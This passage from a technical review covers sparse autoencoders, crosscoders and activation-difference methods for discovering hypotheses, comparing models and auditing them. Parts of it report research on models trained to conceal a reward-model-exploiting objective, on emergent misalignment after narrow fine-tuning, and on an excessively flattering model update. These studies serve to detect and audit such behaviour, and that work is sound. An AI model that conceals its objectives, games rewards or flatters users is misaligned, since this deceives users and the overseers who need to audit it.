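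HypotheSAEs differs from its rivals in other ways besides its sparse autoencoder, such as how it selects and describes its units. At the suggestion of the conference's reviewers, Movva and colleagues therefore tested three versions without the autoencoder. One selected 20 entries directly from the embeddings. Another first compressed the embeddings with principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce the number of dimensions in data. The third trained a small network with 20 hidden units to predict the outcome. The best of these produced 30 significant hypotheses out of 60, against 45 for the full method, and predicted the outcomes only slightly less well.

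The sparse autoencoder made a real difference, but the count without it, 30, is still higher than the 24 for NLParam, the strongest outside method. HypotheSAEs beat NLParam by 21 hypotheses, of which about 15 are due to the sparse autoencoder and the rest to other parts of the method.

### False hypotheses and missed ones

The held-out test is very good at filtering out patterns that arose by luck. If none of the 288 latents for headlines were related to clicks, about 14 would still look significant in the training data at the usual 5% threshold, but these chance patterns wouldn't carry over to new headlines. With the stricter threshold of 0.0025, the chance that even one of 20 descriptions unrelated to clicks passes the test is at most about 5%.

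The test doesn't catch a real but misleading pattern if the held-out data share the flaw that produced it. In the Congress data, the strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", with a separation score of 0.30. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, examined this phrase in speeches from several Congresses. They found that the majority party used this procedural formula about three times as often as the minority. Once they controlled for majority status, party no longer predicted its use, and under a Democratic majority, Democrats used it more than Republicans.

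Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2005–07, so in the data that Movva and colleagues used, being a Republican was practically the same as being in the majority. No held-out sample of those speeches could have separated the two. The topic model picked up similar procedural language, so the sparse autoencoder didn't cause the problem. But the example shows that someone who knows the subject still has to check hypotheses that pass a held-out test.

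Testing the hypotheses a method proposes can't reveal the ones it missed. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, measured omissions by building datasets where they knew the correct answers. They made two collections of bill summaries that differed within each of six topics. Within one topic, for example, one collection covered mental health and the other the drug industry. Only the differences within the three social policy topics counted as correct answers. A language model scored each proposed hypothesis 1 if it was the same as a correct answer, 0.5 if it was related to one and 0 if it was unrelated.

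The standard HypotheSAEs procedure scored 0.56 when social policy made up half of the first collection, and 0.39 when it made up a fifth. In the second case, describing groups of randomly chosen texts scored 0.35, and describing exactly the right groups scored 0.72. The standard procedure's low score isn't surprising, because it wasn't given any information about which differences were wanted. But the researcher would have received a list of valid hypotheses about other topics, with no sign that anything was missing.

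Xu and colleagues then changed only the selection step, so that it compares texts within each topic and gives rare topics more weight. This version scored 0.73 when social policy was rare, as high as describing the right groups did. The dictionary already contained the necessary latents, but the regression had not selected them.

They also tested differences that reverse over time. If a subject is typical of one collection before 2011 and of the other afterwards, the two effects cancel out in the full dataset. The standard procedure scored 0.48, not much above the 0.42 for random groups. A version that let a latent's weight depend on the period scored 0.60. Both fixes require the researcher to specify in advance which topics or periods might matter, so they rely on some of the prior knowledge that discovery was supposed to make unnecessary.

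In a small test on real data, education researchers rated hypotheses about what distinguishes maths teachers who deal well with pupils' mistakes. Two of the three hypotheses that only the standard procedure found were about managing the class. Those that only the new version found included one about getting pupils to explain concepts to each other. Across this dataset and the Congress dataset, experts gave the new version's unique hypotheses an average of 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.5 for the standard procedure's, but each average covers only five hypotheses.

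Some omissions happen earlier, in the sparse autoencoder itself. In an appendix to the first version of their paper, Movva and colleagues measured how well they could predict the outcome after each step. For headlines, AUROC fell most at the first step, by 0.08, when they replaced the embeddings with the full set of latents. A larger dictionary didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it. For Congress, this step didn't lower performance, which dropped only because the method kept just 20 latents.

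This comparison is a useful partial check for missed hypotheses. If the embeddings predict the outcome much better than the descriptions do, the descriptions are missing something. But the check doesn't show what is missing, and it can't detect anything that the embeddings lack. For example, on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, Sengupta and colleagues found that the first reply succeeded 19.9% of the time and later replies 9.5%. A method that uses only the text of a reply can't find this difference between first and later replies.

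### Competition from language-model agents

Sengupta and colleagues found these patterns with ExperiGen, a system of two language-model agents. One proposes a hypothesis. The other decides how to measure it, writes code, runs statistical tests and reports the results. The first agent then revises or drops the hypothesis. They compared ExperiGen with HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC on ten tasks, using the open model Qwen3-32B to generate hypotheses for all three. The table gives the results for headlines and Congress. GPT-4o made the predictions for methods that needed a language model to make them.

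| Method | Accuracy, headlines | Accuracy, Congress | Significant, headlines | Significant, Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExperiGen | 70.0% | 79.4% | 21 | 20 |
| GPT-4o without hypotheses | 68.2% | 73.7% | – | – |
| HypotheSAEs | 61.9% | 73.9% | 12 | 12 |
| HypoGeniC | 63.2% | 72.6% | 3 | 5 |

Across all ten tasks, ExperiGen found 157 significant hypotheses and HypotheSAEs found 76. On headlines, GPT-4o picked the winner more accurately without any hypotheses than with those from HypotheSAEs. This suggests that the hypotheses left out much of the information GPT-4o already uses to judge headlines, though they can still be useful because a correct prediction doesn't explain why a headline won.

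The headline task put HypotheSAEs at a disadvantage because the benchmark has fewer than 1,000 examples per task, which is little data for training a sparse autoencoder. But ExperiGen was also well ahead on the Congress task, which had 40,000 training examples. The numbers of significant hypotheses are harder to interpret because they depend on how many each method is allowed to propose. For headlines, ExperiGen produced 21 significant hypotheses, which is more than the 20 that Movva and colleagues allowed each method to propose in total.

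The agents' advantage seems to come from revising hypotheses in response to test results. Sengupta and colleagues also ran versions of ExperiGen that proposed hypotheses for headlines without revising them, and these found between 7 and 10 significant ones, fewer than HypotheSAEs did. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a sample of texts and asked it directly for differences, it scored below 0.14 on the datasets where social policy was underrepresented, while the standard HypotheSAEs procedure scored at least 0.38. So the original finding that a sparse autoencoder does better than simple prompting has held up reasonably well, but it doesn't extend to agents that can run their own tests.

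Better language models will probably widen the gap. When Sengupta and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B with OpenAI's o3 for proposing hypotheses, accuracy on headlines from outside the training distribution rose from 65.8% to 70.2%. HypotheSAEs has less to gain, because it uses a language model only to describe latents and apply the descriptions. On headlines the main loss came before that stage, and on Congress that stage caused no loss. Yelp is the exception, because most of the loss there came from turning latents into descriptions. Most of the models in these comparisons are well behind those available by late 2026.

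HypotheSAEs could still be cheaper on very large datasets, although Sengupta and colleagues report that ExperiGen's costs grow with dataset size at a similar rate. The two approaches could also be combined, with an agent taking its first ideas from a list of predictive latents and then looking for confounders like the one behind "unanimous consent".

None of these comparisons includes partly random dictionaries like those of Korznikov and colleagues. The three versions without a sparse autoencoder can't substitute for them, because none used a sparse dictionary.

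### Preference data and the social sciences

The use closest to AI alignment is the study of human preference data. Developers often train chat models on people's choices between two answers. This training rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, whether or not the developers wanted it. The data have the same form as Upworthy's pairs of headlines.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies latents to this problem by building a sparse autoencoder into a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Researchers can then see which latents go with preferred answers. According to GPT-4o's descriptions, one such latent responded to structured, analytical content such as calculations and code, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. These examples are reassuring but not surprising. It would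 be more valuable to find a preference that developers didn't know they were rewarding, and then show that a model changes when they remove it from the data.

In economics, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines latents with statistical methods for testing many hypotheses at once. Its sparse autoencoder learned its concepts from separate text, so they can't have been fitted to chance patterns in the dataset under study. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses latents as tags for comparing and searching collections of text, including language model output.

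The best evidence that such findings are real would be confirmation by other means, which the headline results partly have. Earlier researchers counted emotional words and found that negative words increase clicks and positive words reduce them. This fits the HypotheSAEs findings that embarrassing situations raise click rates and good deeds lower them. However, the earlier researchers studied the same Upworthy experiments, so the agreement is between methods, not independent datasets.

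Upworthy's random assignment shows that one whole headline caused more clicks than another, but not which part of the headline was responsible. Upworthy didn't vary the concepts one at a time, so a headline about being shocked may also be vaguer than its rival. Testing a concept's effect would require writing new headlines that differ only in that concept and showing them to readers.

Sengupta and colleagues did run a similar new experiment, but on web forms rather than headlines. ExperiGen had produced the hypothesis that forms get more sign-ups if they are centred and have a soft shadow. A large consumer brand showed the new design to half of its visitors and got 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 from the old one. Language-model agents generated that hypothesis without using a sparse autoencoder.

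### Relevance to understanding models

HypotheSAEs gives very little support to the original aim of understanding a model's computation. Movva and colleagues never changed the embedding model's activations or studied how it produces an embedding. Their final test measures whether a description predicts what people clicked on, and the result would be the same if the embedding model worked completely differently inside.

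Peng and colleagues can set aside the failures of sparse autoencoders at detection because discovery doesn't require the latents to be faithful to the model. For the same reason, success at discovery can't show that the latents are faithful.

The comparison with versions that lack a sparse autoencoder offers some evidence for a narrower claim, that a sparse dictionary can divide a dense list of numbers into parts that are much easier to put into words. Descriptions of latents had an average F1 score of 0.84, while the best alternative reached 0.64. This was one of the things early proponents of sparse dictionaries had hoped for. The comparison doesn't test whether a model uses those parts when it computes.

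## Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders for comparing models

HypotheSAEs searches for concepts that distinguish one group of texts from another. A similar search over two language models' answers to the same prompts can show how the models differ. Researchers call this model diffing when they haven't specified the differences in advance.

Ordinary evaluations measure only what somebody thought to measure, so they can miss other changes in a new version of a model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest that model diffing might have caught the problem before release.

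Sparse dictionaries can help compare two models in two ways. Researchers can run both models' answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder, and look for latents that fire more often on one model's answers. This works even for models available only through an online interface. Or they can train a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on the activations of both models at once, which requires access to both models' internals. The obvious baseline for the reader method is a language model that reads the same answers and lists the differences. It can't find differences that never show up in the answers, so crosscoders need other baselines.

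### Reading two models' answers with a sparse autoencoder

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in December 2025, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with a dictionary of 65,536 latents that Goodfire had published. They ran each answer through the reader and recorded which latents fired anywhere in it. For each latent, they then subtracted the share of one model's answers in which it fired from the share of the other's. A language model wrote new descriptions for the 200 latents with the largest differences and condensed them into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model judged whether each answer had each hypothesised property.

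The method did reasonably well in tests where the right answer was known. The top latents scored 0.75 out of 1 on film descriptions from different genres and 0.8 on answers that one model had written in different tones, using Xu and colleagues' scale for matching correct answers. Jiang and colleagues then compared real models and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models.

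They also built two baselines in which a language model compared pairs of answers, proposed differences, and then either summarised or clustered them. The hypotheses from the sparse autoencoder had larger frequency differences on average, and the baselines used two to eight times as many tokens. The autoencoder's tags can be reused, whereas a language model has to read the answers again for every new comparison. The token counts leave out the training of the dictionary, which Goodfire had already done. The gain in quality was clearest when one model was compared with nine others. In the other comparisons, similar shares of each method's hypotheses passed the judge's check.

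### A retest with a stronger baseline

In February 2026, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues developed the language-model baseline further in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Neel Nanda worked on both this paper and the study by Jiang and colleagues, so it was not an attack by outsiders.

They improved the sparse-autoencoder method too. The reader now saw the prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means one thing after a question about helping a friend and another after a question about hurting one. They also let the method propose 40 hypotheses instead of ten. The baseline had four steps:

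1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads a prompt and both answers, and lists the differences.
2. An algorithm clusters differences with similar embeddings, whichever model they refer to.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarises each cluster as one hypothesis.
4. The method attributes the behaviour to the model that most of the cluster's entries refer to, and drops the cluster if fewer than 65% of them agree.

Both methods used answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, again the judge, received each pair of answers in random order and classified the behaviour as stronger in one of them or in neither. It wasn't told which model the hypothesis referred to.

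Kempf and colleagues kept two quantities apart that a frequency difference combines. The frequency f of a hypothesis is the share of pairs in which the judge sees the behaviour in one answer more than in the other. Its accuracy a is the share of those pairs in which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis predicts. With this kind of judge, the frequency difference is

$$f \times (2a - 1)$$

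Suppose a behaviour appears in 10% of 500 pairs, always in the predicted model. The judge is then right 50 times and never wrong, so the difference is 50/500 = 0.1. Now suppose another behaviour appears in every pair, but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. The judge is right 275 times and wrong 225 times, so the difference is (275 − 225)/500 = 0.1. The two behaviours get the same score, even though the first distinguishes the models perfectly when it appears and the second does so only slightly better than chance.

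The measure also favours common behaviours over important ones, since the difference can never exceed the frequency. One of the models in the retest sometimes gave harmful advice. The baseline's hypothesis about this was 100% accurate, but its frequency was only 3.4%, so its frequency difference was 0.034. The hypothesis that the same model gives shorter answers scored 0.73. Larger average differences, like those Jiang and colleagues reported, are therefore weak evidence that a method finds what a safety researcher would most want to know.

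Kempf and colleagues compared three pairs of models. Two pairs were a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The third pair was two releases of the same Google model.

| Pair | Found by the baseline | Found by the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, much shorter answers, invented facts | Harmful advice presented as a simple or confident solution, aggressive business strategies |
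| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter answers, repetition, invented facts | Shorter answers, repetition, patterns at the end of the text |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview versions | More tables and clearer headings in the preview | More of the characters that draw tables, more headings, more mathematical notation in the preview |

Simple counts confirmed several of these findings. The fine-tuned Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's, a change Google had not documented.

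Neither method was clearly better. Both averaged above 87% accuracy on the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but on the Gemini pair the sparse autoencoder was ahead, at 72.3% to 63.4%. Frequencies were broadly similar. Three language models rated how interesting the hypotheses were from 1 to 5, and both methods averaged between 1.8 and 2.7, so most of the hypotheses were fairly uninteresting.

The most consistent difference was in how abstract the same three models rated the hypotheses. The baseline's averaged between 3.8 and 4.3, and the sparse autoencoder's between 2.4 and 3.5. For example, one baseline hypothesis was that the preview version organises information in tables, while the sparse autoencoder's equivalent was that it uses more pipe characters and hyphens. The judge also usually accepted more of the baseline's hypotheses on the data that had produced them, perhaps partly because the same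 language model wrote and judged them.

The retest removes the main reason to think sparse autoencoders are better at this task, but it doesn't refute all of the earlier result. Kempf and colleagues didn't measure cost, and they never compared one model with many others, the setting where Jiang and colleagues had found the clearest advantage. The two methods also found somewhat different things, so someone checking a new release might reasonably run both.

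Researchers can make the language-model approach more rigorous without adding a dictionary. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model typically receives 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. A statistical test on other prompts then checks whether the difference is real, correcting for the number of hypotheses.

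### The difference that neither method found

Both methods missed the one thing the Gemma model was trained to do, which was to assume that its user is female. Kempf and colleagues had first confirmed that the model did this when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding.

Kempf and colleagues then looked for the assumption that the user is female in the kind of data that the two methods had seen. A language model rated how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to elicit it, and only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. They sampled 200 answers to each of these from both versions of Gemma. Judges found that fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the versions. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judging was also unreliable. In one case, the judge decided that advice to dress modestly, "especially for women",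 assumed a female reader in one answer but not in a nearly identical one.

The answers contained almost no evidence of the assumption, so a better method of reading them would not have helped. Prompts about clothes or dating might have, but choosing them requires some idea of what to look for. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. This is the best argument for using sparse dictionaries to compare activations, which a language model that only reads text cannot do.

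### How a crosscoder compares activations

Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines how well crosscoders compare a base model, trained only to continue text, with the chat model developers make from it.

Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder computes a single list of latent values $f_j$ from their activations $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. Each latent has two directions, one for each model, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild both sets of activations:

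$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

In the original version, training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2 \right)$$

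If only the chat model has a concept, the crosscoder doesn't need a direction for it in the base model, and the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero. This gives a simple test for latents that are specific to one model:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2 - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2\right)}\right)$$

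A latent whose length is 2 in the chat model and 1.8 in the base model scores 0.55. Minder and colleagues count latents that score from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, above 0.9 as chat-only and below 0.1 as base-only.

### Latents that only seemed specific to one model

The test assumes that a length of zero means the concept is absent, but the penalty can produce a zero in two other ways.

Complete shrinkage can make a latent look chat-only even when both models have its concept. If the concept has strength r in a model's activations and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength s, that model's part of the loss is (r − s)² + λs. This is smallest at s = r − λ/2, or at zero if r is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 2 in the chat model is reconstructed at 1.8, while the same concept at strength 0.15 in the base model is reconstructed at zero. The latent then has Δ = 1, the score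 of a chat-only latent.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a concept that both models share into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together. Suppose the concept has a strength of 2 in both models. One shared latent incurs a penalty of λ(2 + 2), and the two separate latents incur λ·2 + λ·2, which is the same. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared latent, and the split version looks like two model-specific concepts.

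To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each apparently chat-only latent and calculated the scaling factor at which it best fits the base model's activations. They divided this by the corresponding factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They called this method latent scaling and applied it separately to the reconstruction and to the leftover error, which let them tell the two problems apart.

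On Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed this check. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest latents across a batch of texts. This removes the direct pressure to shrink directions, and splitting a concept between two latents now uses two of the limited number that can be active. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. Some fired on requests for harmful instructions, and others on questions about the model's feelings or on false statements, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Texas.

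They also tested whether the latents affected behaviour. They added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how closely its predictions matched those of the real chat model. For the first few words of an answer, the half of the latents with the highest Δ in the new crosscoder closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, a high Δ didn't help.

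The repair worked, but a simpler alternative soon looked better. A crosscoder is still biased towards shared latents, because each one helps to rebuild two sets of activations. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Dumas, Minder and Nanda instead subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. This autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. It also has less to rebuild. In the small-model comparison in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the difference autoencoder reconstructs 960 numbers per token and the crosscoder 1,920.

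Neither a sparse autoencoder nor a crosscoder shows by itself that a model uses what a latent represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends treating supposedly model-specific latents as hypotheses that need further checks. For example, a latent for confessing past faults may appear only in the fine-tuned model's dictionary, even though someone could steer the original model to confess too.

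### Comparing models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken extended crosscoders to models that don't share an architecture, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model. Latents in Qwen's part aren't used to reconstruct Llama's activations, so training doesn't push them to become shared. On artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of the model-specific concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but also produced more false positives.

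In Qwen's part of the dictionary, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Unsteered, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering towards the latent produced propaganda, and steering away from it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. These latents did not completely surprise them, because earlier research had led them to expect ideological differences.

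One unexpected difference between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model was a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then usually made up the text it was asked to reproduce.

The method made a real discovery, but most of the latents it reserved for one model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend it as a first screen. Its findings also varied with the random seed. The latent for Chinese Communist Party positions appeared in all three training runs, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two.

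Their main comparisons were with other crosscoders. But refusals over copyright and evasive answers about Tiananmen Square are visible in the models' outputs, so a language model reading those outputs could plausibly find them too if the prompts covered those subjects. The crosscoder's advantage may be that it depends less on which prompts are chosen, but they did not test this.

### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

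Researchers at OpenAI used latents to explain emergent misalignment, a change in behaviour that people had already noticed. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, it sometimes starts behaving badly in unrelated situations.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI's researchers measured how strongly each latent fired before and after fine-tuning, then searched the roughly 1,000 with the largest differences. They found latents for personas, which are characters that a model can adopt, and steering with these latents could control the misalignment. The directions already existed in the original model but only became reliably active after fine-tuning.

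A list of changed outputs could not have shown this. The finding suggests that the training had strengthened a character the model could already play, and gives developers something specific to monitor or suppress. Detecting the misalignment is much easier, though. In the retest by Kempf and colleagues, a language model found from the answers alone that the fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice.

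The procedure may not transfer easily to other comparisons. Dumas and colleagues tried a variant of it on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and the latents it picked out were not interpretable. The possible reasons they gave included that the two models differ too much and that their variant skipped OpenAI's step of filtering latents by their effect on behaviour.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, used a related sparse method to explain why models trained to reason at length often write words such as "wait" before reconsidering an answer. They trained a sparse approximation of the changes this training made to part of each layer, and traced the use of these words to 2.4% of its components. Removing those components from the approximation more than halved the length of the answers, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks.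 Only about 8% of the components they classified were directly related to reasoning, while far more responded to ordinary language or technical subjects.

### Activation differences without a dictionary

Researchers can compare models' activations directly, without latents. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 pieces of random web text through models before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at each of the first five tokens and averaged the results. They then translated the average difference into related words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. They called this method the Activation Difference Lens.

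For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and steering made the model write about cakes in response to unrelated requests. Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave results like these to an agent based on GPT-5, along with five chances to question both models. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models reached 39%, even with 50 questions. Access to activations therefore helped a great deal, even when the agent used only a simple average of them.

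The test models made this task unusually easy. Every training example for a model was about the same subject, so the model learned to represent that subject all the time. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grades fell below the level for identifying the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. A method that works only on narrowly trained models may do much worse on a real product.

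Kassem and colleagues designed their Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where the earlier crosscoders often fail because small changes contribute little to the reconstruction error. They added a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \rVert_2^2$$

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model, the $W$ terms contain the latents' directions in each model, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the values of latents not reserved as shared. These latents alone must account for the difference between the models.

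The new crosscoder found latents that affected the trained behaviour in all ten model organisms, while the best earlier design did so in six. Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a model and found no latent that stood out as specific to either. This is reassuring because the original crosscoder produced false positives.

However, the crosscoder did not beat the Activation Difference Lens, which uses a simple average. The two methods scored similarly on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both got full marks on models trained to hide a word in a guessing game. The Activation Difference Lens scored higher on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The comparison is rough, because Kassem and colleagues used the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens instead of running it again, and their own grader couldn't query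 the models. Still, they trained the crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, while the Activation Difference Lens needs only the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. The crosscoder does provide separate latents that researchers can inspect and steer, such as one for misaligned answers and another for refusals.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) later used a method even simpler than the Activation Difference Lens. It needs only logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. The method subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's on ordinary web text, and counts which tokens are most often among the 100 with the largest increases. It worked better than the Activation Difference Lens at every tested mixture of fine-tuning data and unrelated text, including one with twice as much unrelated text.

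Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to have 52 hidden biases. The tokens included "chocolate", which matched a bias towards adding chocolate to recipes, and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another bias. In total, the tokens related to at least a third of the biases. The method needs the logits of both models and, in its current form, a shared vocabulary of tokens, so it can't replace a crosscoder for comparing Llama with Qwen. For comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, it is now the baseline that a sparse dictionary has to beat. Kocher and colleagues compared it with the Activation Difference Lens but not with a crosscoder, so it is unclear whether a crosscoder would find any of the biases the method missed.

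## Sparse autoencoders in audits for hidden objectives

The 52 biases that Kocher and colleagues searched for come from an experiment in alignment auditing, which means investigating whether a model has an undesired objective or a hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret objective, then challenged four teams of researchers to find it. This was a discovery task, since nobody told the teams what to look for. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that led to the answer.

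### The hidden objective

The model's objective was to do whatever it had learned would score well with the reward models that developers use to train chatbots, whether or not users would like it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective in two stages. First, its training text included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Then further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

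The other five preferences help show whether such a model has learned a general aim or just a set of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with a simpler training method. Their model also exploited biases they had left out of the second stage. An auditor who notices chocolate in odd places has therefore found only a symptom, and the teams had to find its cause.

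Three of the four teams succeeded. They could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers.

With the sparse autoencoder, researchers first looked at which latents were active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written any of its answer. They then interpreted these latents from the texts that activated them. The autoencoder's training data included the synthetic documents, so those texts could include descriptions of the biases.

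Sheshadri and colleagues tried something similar without that advantage, using a dictionary that Goodfire had trained on ordinary chats. They added up each latent's activation on the marker across many prompts and examined the 20 with the highest totals. One fired on the synthetic documents and when the model exploited a bias, for instance by giving a country's population in brackets or urging the user to vote. But in the original Llama model, the same latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual description would probably not have helped an auditor much. The researchers already knew the objective and were unsure whether this latent would have led a team to it.

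### Searching the training data directly

Semantic search finds texts by their meaning, so a query about reward models can return documents that use different words. In a follow-up to the game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues found that searching the training data this way also worked well. Marks later called it a good baseline and concluded that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than the team had realised.

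The sparse autoencoder worked in the sense that auditors used it and found the hidden objective. Showing that they needed it would require running the same audit with and without it. A human team can't do both, because it knows the objective after the first audit.

Language-model agents can start each attempt afresh. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the auditing game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the developers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic reported that semantic search and the interpretability tools were both key to winning.

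But the sparse autoencoder's contribution depended on its training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, those earlier agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the synthetic documents. This raised the worry that the autoencoder was mostly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

If so, its role in this kind of audit is narrow. A developer with the training data can search it directly. An outside auditor with only the model can't train a dictionary on that data, and a dictionary trained on other text didn't work.

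Prompting also revealed part of the hidden objective. One technique has the model continue a passage written about the assistant in the third person, instead of answering as the assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in the original study this revealed information about the reward-model biases in 11.4% of samples, and an auditor could easily have taken a hundred samples.

### The same game with descriptions in plain language

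In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. It has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under investigation. One turns a list of activations into a short text, and the other turns the text back into activations. Training minimises the reconstruction error, as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but a few sentences replace the latents. The tool's output is already in words, so nobody has to interpret a direction from example texts.

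The researchers trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that excluded the synthetic documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then audited the model with different combinations of tools. To win, the agent had to show in its report that the model had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

| Training data the agent could search | Adding the sparse autoencoder | Adding the natural language autoencoder |
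|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable gain | Agents could find the objective |
| First stage only | No reliable gain | No gain, since search alone did well |
| All stages | No reliable gain | More wins |

The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but none for the idea that connects them. The natural language autoencoder's output often included that idea and sometimes named the Oxford study. Agents did better with only the first-stage data than with all the training data. They tended to assume that misalignment arises late in training, so when they had the later data, they mostly searched there.

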